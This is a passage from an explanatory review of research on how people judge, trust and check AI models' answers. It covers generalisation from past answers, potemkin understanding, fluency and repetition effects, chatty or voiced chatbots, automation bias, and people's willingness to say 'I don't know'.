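Dreyfuss and Raux think the human-like presentation affected how people interpreted the results. People who can solve hard problems can nearly always solve easy ones. Someone who expects the same of an AI will see it succeed on hard problems and give it the easy ones too, even after seeing it do worse on them than a human does. On this account, attributing understanding to a model has more to do with what people infer from its successes than with how much they trust it. That might explain why the presentation had an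 effect here but almost none in the other experiments, where people saw few or no results. However, the sample was small, and the two versions differed in several ways, so it is uncertain which difference was responsible.

### From one good answer to the next task

Reviewers constantly make such inferences because nobody can test a model on everything. The property manager has seen the model summarise some leases well, and she uses them to predict how it will handle the next one.

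In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) study how people use a language model's performance on one question to predict its performance on another, which they call the *human generalisation function*. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had done on a different question, and then estimated again. The researchers collected 18,972 such examples, covering 79 kinds of task.

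For most pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one did not change people's beliefs about whether it would answer the other correctly. Most people thought, for example, that a right answer about a television sitcom had no bearing on arithmetic. When people did update their beliefs, the pattern was regular enough that a small language model could learn to predict it, and they updated more after mistakes than after correct answers. But their inferences were often wrong. Llama-2, a model from 2023, correctly answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy but failed to identify which of two short stories described a clearly immoral act. It also worked out where one player stood at the end of a football match but got an almost identical question about another player wrong.

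A more capable model can do worse in practice if people misjudge what it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do both arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not simpler single-variable calculus. If people recognise the limits of the first model, they ask it only for arithmetic and every answer is right. If they conclude that the second model is good at maths in general and ask it equally often for all three kinds of problem, a third of its answers will be wrong.

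They also tested whether real models have this problem, using a score for how well people's expectations match a model's performance:

score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if not, b is the person's estimate of the chance that it answers correctly, and α is the weight of a wrong answer relative to a right one. The score rewards confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones. GPT-4 had the best average score of eight models at α = 1, which suits someone who will use a model when it is more likely right than wrong, but the worst at α = 99, which suits someone who wants to be 99% sure the model is right before using it.

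The results support a more modest claim than Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that larger models can induce false confidence. At α = 99, where almost all of the score comes from questions the model got wrong, GPT-4 scored 0.379 and Alpaca, a much weaker model, had the best score, 0.392. These scores mean that people would have given each model a little over a 60% chance of getting those questions right. People were about equally overconfident in both models, and GPT-4 made fewer mistakes overall. The expectations were also predictions from the small language model trained on the survey, and respondents did not know which model they were judging.

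Other evidence also supports the idea that people expect too much consistency. Participants in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) expected an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. Dreyfuss and Raux asked over a thousand people to predict performance on maths problems. For each ten percentage points by which a problem was harder for humans, people lowered their forecast by 6.5 points for a human and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's actual performance was unrelated to how hard the problems were for humans, so although people evidently saw it as somewhat different from a person, they underestimated the difference.

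This way of thinking can also lead people to trust a model too little. In another of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, parents saw useless answers from a real chatbot that gives parenting advice. Some answers missed the point as a person might, such as explaining where to install a car seat when the question was which brand to buy. Others were just as useless but stranger. Although the chatbot is accurate most of the time, 39% of parents chose a link to it over a link to articles after the stranger mistakes, compared with 49% after the more human ones. The corresponding danger is that a reviewer will forgive mistakes that a competent colleague might have made, such as a wrong notice period.

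A more recent experiment suggests that people don't always react this way. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid real money for the chance to use the tool, with a 50-cent reward if it produced the right diagram.

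People bid less when they had seen more errors (27 cents after one, 24 after three and 21 after five). Bids did not differ significantly between people who had seen the tool fail on simple diagrams (23 cents) and those who had seen it fail on complex ones (25 cents). Failures on simple diagrams did lower people's stated expectations of AI's usefulness slightly more, so attitudes again changed without a significant change in behaviour.

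The bids also responded weakly to the number of errors. Someone who expected the failures to continue at the same rate, and who cared only about average winnings, would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents, a fall of 20 cents, whereas the participants' bids fell by 6 cents. The comparison is rough because participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves and may have doubted their ability to do so. But the weak response is consistent with the quiz, where the accuracy of the advice made no difference to how often people took it.

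Anthis and colleagues propose that two things matter: whether a tool's errors fall where the user expects, and how clearly the user can see where they fall. A calculator is unlike a person, but people know what it can and cannot do. The diagrams in their experiment were ordered by difficulty, so participants could easily spot even an odd pattern of failures, whereas errors in a lease summary have no such pattern.

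### When is it a mistake to credit a model with understanding?

When a person explains a concept correctly, others usually conclude that she can use it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* why this inference is normally reasonable but may fail for a model.

An exam can test understanding of a subject with a tiny share of the possible questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. A student who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to reveal the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues define a *keystone* as a minimal set of questions that no human could answer correctly while misunderstanding the concept. If a model can misunderstand in ways that humans do not, it may answer every question in the keystone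 correctly and still misunderstand the concept. They call this *potemkin understanding*, after the Russian villages that were supposedly only façades.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, using a correct definition as the initial test of understanding. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example that met given conditions, and equally often when asked to edit one. They were wrong about 28% of the time when judging whether something was an example, which the paper reports as a 55% failure rate because its scale sets random guessing at 100%. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then recognized that they did not.

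One problem with the argument is that a single correct definition is weak evidence of understanding, and teachers usually ask for more. Mancoridis and colleagues simulated a stricter test that also required several correct uses of the concept, but it predicted further success only modestly better. Another problem is that people who can define a concept might fail these tasks too. The researchers reply with examples of mistakes that, in their judgement, nobody who understood the concept would make, but they did not measure this. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old and far less capable than current ones, so the failure rates should not be applied to current models. The logical point about exams still holds for any model whose mistakes differ from people's.

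*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) challenges the inference that such failures show a model lacks understanding. People make predictable mistakes too. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, they answer without noticing that it was Noah. They also judge two things happening together to be more likely than one of them alone, which is impossible. Psychologists conclude from this that people use shortcuts that fail in certain situations, not that they cannot reason about probability. A model's failures may be of the same sort.

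This is a good reply, but an overseer can leave the dispute unsettled as long as she knows where the errors will be. Assuming that a highly capable model understands its task is often a sensible way to predict what it will do, and someone who insisted that it was only shuffling words might throw away a lot of good work. The belief becomes a mistake when it leads to wrong predictions, as when the manager assumes that a model that can explain break clauses must have found the one in this lease.

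Even an accurate belief about a model's general ability is of limited use in checking its output. It can help a reviewer decide how suspicious to be of a summary before she reads it, which affects her threshold for rejecting it (c). But it applies equally to every summary the model produces, so it cannot help her tell flawed summaries from sound ones (d′). To do that, she needs to know something more specific, such as that the model often overlooks amendments at the back of a document. She would then check the back, whatever she believed about the model's understanding.

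Teaching people this kind of knowledge has proved difficult. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) examines an earlier attempt that failed to make people more accurate when they worked with a model. The models did fail in regular patterns, so there was something to teach. The more likely cause was the automated method for discovering those patterns. The measure of success may also have been wrong. Someone who rightly rejects the model's answer has done what an overseer should do, but if she cannot solve the problem herself, her final answer is still wrong and the study records no benefit from the teaching.

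## Do polished prose and a human manner make people check less?

People are somewhat more likely to believe an answer if it is easy to read or has a human manner. There is much less evidence that either quality makes them check less, because most experiments measure how accurate or trustworthy participants think an answer is. Such ratings can be a poor guide to whether people look anything up.

### Why easy reading feels like truth

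A statement can be easy to take in for reasons unrelated to whether it is true. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists contrast between print and background, readable fonts and handwriting, clear audio and a familiar accent. People notice the ease but often not its source, and may take it as a sign that the statement is true. This habit has some basis, since a statement can also be easy to take in because it fits what people already know, but it misleads them when the ease comes from presentation, such as a readable font.

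In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested whether people are more likely to believe statements that are easier to read. They asked 229 undergraduates to judge whether 32 statements about well-known and obscure cities, such as "Osorno is in Chile", were true. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which stand out on a white screen, and others in fainter colours such as yellow. The students judged the clear statements true more often than chance would predict, but did not do so for the faint ones. Colour has no bearing on geography, so ease of reading must have influenced their judgments. The effect was very small, at about 0.13 standard deviations.

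Repetition, which also makes a statement easier to take in, has a larger effect. In a typical experiment on the *illusory truth effect*, people read statements whose truth they are unlikely to know. They later judge a mixture of those statements and new ones, and rate the repeated ones as truer. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. The raw results probably overstate the effect, because small studies reported larger effects. The estimate after correcting for this is that repetition raises truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a repeated statement will seem truer than a new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition made no difference.

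The effect persists when people have relevant knowledge and when researchers pay them to be accurate, though it is unreliable for extremely implausible statements. A notice period of three months is plausible. The manager may read it in the summary, then in a list of key dates, and then in the email that the model drafts for the client. By then, the repeated error may feel to her like agreement between three sources.

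Psychologists disagree about why repetition makes statements more believable. The main explanation is processing fluency, which holds that repeated statements are easier to process and that people take this ease as a sign of truth. In support of this, the effect can reverse when people learn to associate ease with falsehood. A rival account, the *referential theory*, holds that repetition strengthens the links between ideas in memory, so the statement seems to fit with what the person knows. Both could be right. If fluency explains most of the effect, a smoothly written error should be persuasive the first time someone reads it, whereas if the referential theory does, a model that repeats an error consistently is a bigger danger than one that writes well.

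Ye and colleagues also found that the effect depends on what people do when they first see a statement, and they suggest asking people to judge its truth then. Reviewers therefore have a reason to check a summary on first reading instead of skimming it and coming back later.

However, participants in these experiments usually have only a feeling to judge by, whereas the manager can check the lease. A slight feeling that "three months" is right will do no harm if she opens clause 31 and reads "six". It does harm if she doesn't open the lease because of it, and experiments on truth ratings don't measure whether people check less.

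### Hard-to-read type does not make people reason better

If smooth text makes readers careless, they might take more care when text is hard to read. Alter and colleagues reported this effect in 2007. They gave 40 Princeton students the Cognitive Reflection Test, three puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, though most people think of ten. Students who received the test in a hard-to-read font solved an average of 2.45 puzzles, compared with 1.90 for those who received it in a normal font. The finding became famous, and Daniel Kahneman included it in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*.

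The original result did not replicate. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, for a total of 7,367 participants. On average, people solved 1.42 puzzles in the hard-to-read font and 1.43 in the normal one. The effect in the original experiment came from a single puzzle, which 16 of 20 students solved in the hard-to-read font and 4 of 20 solved in the normal font. Half of a separate sample of 300 Princeton students solved that puzzle, so the original normal-font group probably did badly by chance.

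Alter and colleagues also reported that a hard-to-read font helped people judge whether a conclusion followed from its premises. Many Labs 2, a large international project, found no such benefit, according to FORRT's *Overcoming intuition*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications. The difference was −0.03 standard deviations, compared with 0.64 in the original study.

The result closest to proofreading came from an earlier experiment, which reported that people did better on the question about how many animals Moses took on the Ark when it was in a hard-to-read font. Meyer and colleagues describe an attempt to repeat this, which also failed. Across four of their experiments, people took slightly longer over the puzzles in the hard font (53 seconds against 50) but did no better. The font may help people remember what they read, perhaps because they read it more slowly.

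This is consistent with Reber and Schwarz, who found that clear print makes statements more believable, an effect on the reader's threshold for doubt (c). The failed claim was that difficult print makes people reason better, which would help them tell right answers from wrong ones (d′). A firm that printed every AI summary in pale grey italics might make its reviewers slightly more doubtful of everything, including the correct clauses, but there is no reason to expect them to find more errors.

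### Work that looks finished

People call a model's writing polished when it has headings, sounds confident and leaves nothing unresolved. Length may also contribute to this impression. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in answers without making their judgements more accurate.

An early study of programmers suggested that polished writing can hide errors. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir et al., 2024) compared ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with human-written answers. About half of ChatGPT's answers contained incorrect information. Twelve programmers overlooked it 39% of the time, and they preferred ChatGPT's answers in about a third of cases, partly because those answers were comprehensive and well written. The error rate is for a 2023 model and does not apply to current ones. The study did not vary writing style, so the programmers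 might have missed the same mistakes in less polished answers.

More recent evidence comes from ordinary use of Claude. Anthropic (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations from one week for its *AI Fluency Index*, where "fluency" means skill in using AI. A Claude model classified whether each conversation showed any of 11 behaviours, such as checking a fact or setting a format. In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, code or an interactive tool.

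| What the user did | Difference when Claude produced an artifact (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Refined the work over several exchanges | +9.7 |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Noted missing context | −5.2 |

People put more work into telling Claude what they wanted and less into examining the result. They may have treated the output as finished because it looked finished. But Anthropic also lists innocent explanations. People may produce artifacts for tasks where factual precision matters less, such as designing the look of an app. They may also check the work in ways the conversation wouldn't show, such as running the code or showing a draft to a colleague.

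The second explanation is much more convincing for code than for documents. Someone who runs a faulty program will often see it fail, but a wrong notice period in a lease summary can go undetected until the tenant tries to leave. The published comparison combines code and documents, so it cannot show whether people check documents less.

When users refined the work over several exchanges, they were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning and four times as likely to note missing context. Conversations with artifacts involved more refinement than others, so we would expect them to contain more scrutiny, but they contained less. Among conversations with similar amounts of refinement, the drop associated with artifacts is therefore probably larger than the table shows.

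Still, these were different people doing different tasks, so the comparison cannot show that polish itself reduced the checking.

### A voice has more effect than the word "I"

In the experiments by Hou, Inie and their colleagues, describing AI in human terms had little effect on what people thought of it. A system's own manner might matter more, because users encounter it in every answer. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), Cohn and colleagues varied two features of that manner. They had 2,165 US adults ask an imitation language model 20 prewritten questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. The answers were the same for everyone except for the opening, which was either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". Some people only read the answers, while others also heard a synthetic voice read them aloud.

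The voice made people see the system as more human-like and rate its answers as more accurate. It did not change how trustworthy they found the system overall, or whether they said they would check an answer against other sources.

The voice may have worked through repetition, though, rather than by seeming human. People who heard the answers also had them on the screen, so they took in everything twice, and repetition alone tends to make statements seem truer. Having people read each answer twice in silence would help separate the two explanations. The ratings also do not show whether the voice made people worse at spotting mistakes, because the analysis did not compare right answers with wrong ones.

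The word "I" did not make the system seem more human. It made answers about medication seem more accurate and less risky to rely on, but had the opposite effect on answers about careers. Cohn and colleagues speculate that "I" suggested an expert when the topic was medication and a mere opinion when it was careers. They also point out that people may have stopped noticing the opening phrase because it was always the same, whereas the voice lasted the whole answer. A chatbot that uses "I" throughout, with opinions and apologies, might have more effect than one that uses it once per answer.

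People who saw the system as more human-like also rated it as more trustworthy. Yet the voice made the system seem more human-like without detectably raising trust ratings. Similarly, the companion video in Chen and colleagues' experiment changed beliefs but had no clear effect on reliance. Perhaps the two ratings were linked because people who readily see human qualities in a machine also readily trust it.

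Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, report similar effects among 1,530 US adults from four generations. Speech again made people see the system as more human-like and its answers as more accurate, while the system's use of "I" had no general effect. The youngest group, aged 18 to 26, saw the system as less human-like, trusted it less and rated its answers as less accurate than older people did. But speech influenced them in the same way as everyone else, so their greater scepticism did not seem to protect them from this.

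The generations also differed in which answers they said they would check. Baby boomers, aged 58 to 78, were more likely to check information about medication and health disorders, while the youngest group was more likely to check information about cooking. Plausibly, people check what they expect to act on, which would have little to do with the system's manner. However, these were stated intentions, and people can easily say they would check an answer when they don't have to do it.

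### Friendly delivery of false claims

A chatbot can also seem human by being warm and responsive. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) found in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, a study of more than 2,000 interactions, that warmth and cognitive empathy (grasping what another person thinks or feels) predicted both anthropomorphism and trust. Competence predicted trust but not anthropomorphism, so people can evidently trust a model for its competence without thinking it is human-like.

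*Chat but Verify* (Liao and Sundar, 2026), an experiment with 477 participants, tested whether a conversational manner makes people believe false claims. McVerry (2026) describes the procedure in a Penn State article, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. The researchers told participants that they were helping test a new AI health assistant. Each participant chose one question from a list, received a false answer, and rated the chatbot's credibility. The chatbot's style was more conversational for some participants than for others. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

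People found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. Liao and Sundar attribute this to people being less likely to apply the *negative machine heuristic* to a conversational chatbot. This heuristic is a rule of thumb that machines are mechanical, cannot make subjective judgements and cannot detect emotions.

This explanation is slightly odd for belief in a medical claim, since detecting emotions does not help anyone compare ginger with chemotherapy. It also fits poorly with Colombatto and colleagues' finding that people who credited ChatGPT with more feelings took slightly less of its advice, though that finding concerned general-knowledge questions. Sundar's simpler explanation is that a conversational answer seems tailored to the user's question. If so, the conversational manner may raise belief by making the chatbot seem to have understood the problem.

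Every answer in the experiment was false, so the results cannot show whether the conversational style made people worse at telling true claims from false ones or just more willing to believe anything the chatbot produced.

Liao and Sundar also tested ways of prompting people to check. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had to click a button that checked whether evidence supported the answer, some could choose whether to click it, and the rest had no such option. According to McVerry, only people who clicked the button came to trust the chatbot less, and the icon alone did not lower trust. This result is discouraging for developers who rely on small print beneath the chat window.

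People who chose to click may already have been more sceptical. The compulsory button largely avoids this problem, because everyone in that group had to click. It is hardly surprising that people believed a claim less after a check for supporting evidence. It is more informative that only about half of the people with the option used it, even though checking took a single click. Liao and Sundar report that conversational style affected trust and belief, which does not establish that friendlier chatbots discourage people from checking.

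### What people look up

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) directly measured whether people check a chatbot's answers. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a chatbot that was right half the time. Some participants saw a neutral chatbot, while others saw one that gave the same answers but opened with "Amazing question!", added emojis and signed off with an offer to explore the topic further. Participants could check the answers through a button that opened a Google search or with any other source, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

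The chatbot's warm manner had no detectable effect on whether people visited other sources. This is weak evidence of no effect, because the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 for none, which left few people whom a friendlier tone could have swayed. The difference in tone was also modest, since people rated even the neutral chatbot 4.8 out of 7 for warmth, compared with 5.7 for the warm one.

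Warmth roughly doubled the odds that a given participant would agree with the chatbot when it was wrong. Accuracy on those questions did not fall significantly. This is possible because each question had three wrong options, so a participant could switch from one wrong answer to the chatbot's wrong answer without becoming less accurate.

Yazan and colleagues emphasise warmth's effect on wrong answers because its effect on right answers narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057, compared with 0.030). But the two effects were almost the same size, so warmth more plausibly made people readier to agree in general, a shift in c with little change in d′. Even this is uncertain, because the effect across all answers was smaller and not significant. Yazan and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Anderl and colleagues, in which people found information more credible in a conversational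 format than in static text and were worse at detecting inaccuracies. A chatty presentation may therefore also reduce sensitivity.

The differences between people were much larger than any effect of tone. Those who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit ordinary web pages, as the belief explanation predicts. However, the researchers asked about trust after the quiz, when anyone who had been checking had probably found several of the chatbot's mistakes. Checking may therefore have lowered people's trust, in addition to any effect of trust on checking. People were also more likely to visit web pages for questions they considered difficult for the chatbot. They rated the difficulty after answering too, and conflicting search results might make any question look difficult.

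Participants showed little sign of tiring of checking. They sent the chatbot fewer messages as the quiz went on, but kept visiting other sources about as often. But six questions are far too few to show how carefully someone checks their two-hundredth approval of the day, and participants knew that the extension was recording them. Many people left the study when they learned that they had to install it, so those who stayed may have been unusual.

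Visiting more web pages did not make people more accurate, whether the chatbot was right or wrong. The choice of questions may explain why. One question was which non-primate animals were first shown to recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins, but the chatbot answered Asian elephants because a later study of elephants became better known. The researchers had picked the most common misleading answer in the search results, so people could easily find support for the mistake in a quick search.

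People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate overall, and Yazan and colleagues recommend doing so. But the benefit was clear only when the chatbot's first answer was right, and there was no significant difference when it was wrong. People who knew more about chatbots did better when the first answer was wrong, even though they did not check significantly more often, perhaps because they were better at judging what they found.

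## How often do people accept a model's wrong answers?

People often accept a model's wrong answers, though the rate depends heavily on the task. In recent experiments, people who asked a chatbot for help with a reasoning puzzle followed its wrong answer about 80% of the time, and people answering questions about films copied nearly all of its wrong answers. Doctors did better on clinical cases, though far from perfectly. A high rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if a model is usually right and a person has no better source, it can be sensible to accept an answer that turns out to be wrong.

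### Cockpits and clinics

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later documented it among users of clinical decision aids, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. In the best-known early experiment, published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor a simulated cockpit, some with a computerised aid that was usually right and others with only the gauges. Students with the aid missed more of the events it failed to flag than students without it. Some also followed the aid's recommendations when the gauges contradicted them.

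In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey said that people accept wrong automated advice out of complacency, which is more likely when they have several tasks and have come to trust the automation. Kate Goddard and colleagues reviewed studies of clinical decision aids in 2012 and found that wrong advice sometimes led clinicians to drop their own correct decisions.

Critics argue that deferring to a usually reliable aid is rational, so researchers shouldn't call it a bias. This objection fails for the cockpit experiment because the gauges were always accurate and in plain view, so students who followed the aid against them were ignoring better evidence. People in later experiments seldom have evidence that good. Whether the objection holds for each of those experiments depends on how often the AI was right, how well people did alone and what they could have checked.

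A related complaint is that participants have no reason to care. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in or knowledge of the task. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks that resembled their own work. The survey suggests that much of the reported bias may come from participants who had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly. If so, paying participants for accuracy should remove much of it.

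### Reasoning puzzles with a chatbot at hand

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem. Some participants could consult ChatGPT as much as they liked, or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short, confident explanation. The three experiments and a small online replication covered 1,372 people and 9,593 puzzle attempts.

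In the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in a laboratory, some with access to a chatbot. Those without it solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed its advice 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong.

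The 80% overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answer was the one people tend to give anyway. People without the chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so many who "followed" it would have made the same mistake alone. The fall in accuracy is a better measure of harm, but it understates it by including puzzles on which people never consulted the chatbot. In the second experiment, people who used the chatbot at least twice and had no time limit solved 20% of the puzzles when it was wrong. Participants solved 47% of puzzles when they had no chatbot. Heavier users did about as well as the others on a short intelligence test, which is some evidence that they weren't just worse at puzzles.

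These results support the objection that deferring to a model can be rational. The chatbot was right about half the time, slightly more often than people working alone, and participants had no warning that anyone had tampered with it. Consulting it was reasonable because, averaged over right and wrong advice, people with the chatbot solved 51% of the puzzles, about five percentage points more than people without it.

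People who used the chatbot were more overconfident than people who did not. Those without it rated their confidence at 65% on average, about 20 points above their accuracy, while those with it rated theirs at 77%, about 26 points above. With the chatbot, confidence rose roughly twice as much as accuracy, and it was not detectably lower among people who had received more wrong answers.

Shaw and Nave call this pattern *cognitive surrender*, meaning that people adopt an AI's answer as their own with minimal scrutiny. Pooling all the experiments, they classify 73% of the cases in which people consulted a chatbot that gave a wrong answer as surrender. In another 20%, people rejected the chatbot's answer and solved the puzzle, and in the remaining 7% they rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong. However, the classification depends only on the final answer, so someone who read the chatbot's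 explanation carefully and found it convincing would count as having surrendered, as would someone who copied the answer without reading the explanation.

### Time pressure and payment

A deadline did not make people defer to the chatbot more, though it should have if they defer to save effort. In the second experiment, with 485 people, some had 30 seconds for each puzzle. Without a chatbot, the deadline cut accuracy from 47% to 33%. But people with the deadline consulted the chatbot slightly less often (50% of the time, against 54% for the others) and followed its wrong answers about as often (72%, against 75%). The deadline mainly hurt those who rejected the chatbot's advice, because fewer of them found the right answer themselves.

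Payment and feedback had a larger effect. In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and immediately learned whether each answer was right. They behaved as follows after consulting the chatbot.

| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the chatbot's wrong answers | 20.0% | 42.3% |
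| Rejected its right answers | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Sensitivity (d′), from these rates | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Criterion (c), from these rates | 1.0 | 0.8 |

People who received payment and feedback rejected more wrong answers and fewer right ones than the unpaid group, so they were much better at telling them apart. A lower opinion of the chatbot alone would have made them reject more of both. More likely, many people can find such errors when they try, and many in the unpaid group didn't try. The experiment can't separate the effect of payment from that of feedback, because everyone who got one also got the other.

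Even so, paid participants followed 58% of the wrong answers they received. They solved 64% of the puzzles without the chatbot but only 46% when it was wrong, so bad advice still lowered their accuracy. The objection is weaker here because feedback had shown them that the chatbot was unreliable, and on average they would have done better by ignoring it.

People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers, while people who scored higher on the intelligence test or said they enjoyed effortful thinking were less likely to. The link with trust fits the belief explanation, but participants answered the trust questions afterwards, as in the study by Yazan and colleagues.

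### Fewer people say "I don't know"

A reviewer can say she doesn't know instead of approving or rejecting an answer. If the property manager finds that clause 31 refers to a schedule she doesn't have, the right response is to admit that she can't confirm the notice period. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether having an AI answer available makes people less willing to admit ignorance.

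The researchers ran five experiments with 3,132 people, who answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

In Study 1a, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult the model declined 6%. The live model sometimes failed to respond, so Study 1b used stored answers from it instead. In that study, people without AI declined 44% of the questions and people with it declined 3%. In Studies 2 to 4, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In Study 4 the AI's answer appeared automatically beside every question.

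| Study | Payment | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (advice unrequested) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 (advice unrequested) | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Unrequested advice from the AI had as large an effect as advice that people asked for. In Study 4, without payment, the share of wrong answers rose from 38% to 92%. About 33 points of that rise came from people who would otherwise have said they didn't know, and 20 points from people who would otherwise have been right.

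Unpaid participants seem to have copied almost every suggestion. The average score in Study 4 was 7%, and someone who copied all 18 stored answers would have scored between 6% and 11%. One of those answers, that the turtle is green, would have counted as correct, and part of another might have.

Confidence also rose. In Study 2, unpaid participants rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it, while paid participants rated theirs at 38 and 74.

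Payment restored some caution. In Studies 2 and 3, where people chose whether to consult the AI, paid participants consulted it less, and in all three studies they gave more correct answers. In Studies 3 and 4, they also declined to answer more often, but still far less often than people without AI. Based on the averages in Study 4, a paid participant with AI would have lost about 39 cents over the six questions, compared with 4 cents for one without it. Marcoccia and colleagues compare their result with a later study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in which people relied less on an automated aid when they were accountable for accuracy.

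Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the advice cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was almost always wrong. This only partly answers the objection, since participants had no way of knowing the advice was bad. They received no feedback, and the researchers describe no warning that the AI might be unreliable. Chatbots are usually right about what happens in films, and three leading models often answered the same questions correctly when Marcoccia and colleagues tested them. A person with a hazy memory of a film has little reason to trust that memory over a definite answer from a tool that normally works.

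The paid participants' choices also made sense given what they believed. When a right answer earns as much as a wrong one loses, answering gains more than it loses on average if the chance of being right is above one half, and these participants were about 74% confident. It is less clear why a single unsupported sentence about a turtle made them so confident. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that the answer's fluency may be responsible, but they didn't vary it, so trust in AI or the mere presence of an answer would explain the results equally well.

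### Do people learn that a model is unreliable?

People who defer rationally should defer less to a model with a bad record. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI advisor. On the first four, the advisor argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The instructions warned that the advisor might not always be correct.

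In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the last question, the advisor that had always been right persuaded 95% of them, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 61%. The 61% is less alarming given that participants had been unsure about that question and about 40% would have switched by chance. In the second experiment, with 128 students and no feedback, the advisor's record made no difference. The advisor persuaded 90% of participants after four right answers and 89% after four wrong ones.

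In a third experiment, 420 students received randomly assigned feedback. The last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), which made their answers much harder to change. The advisor argued for the wrong answer.

| Share persuaded to give up a correct answer | Advisor previously right | Advisor previously wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
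| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

People quickly learned which advisor to ignore when they got feedback, but didn't learn at all without it. The difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance.

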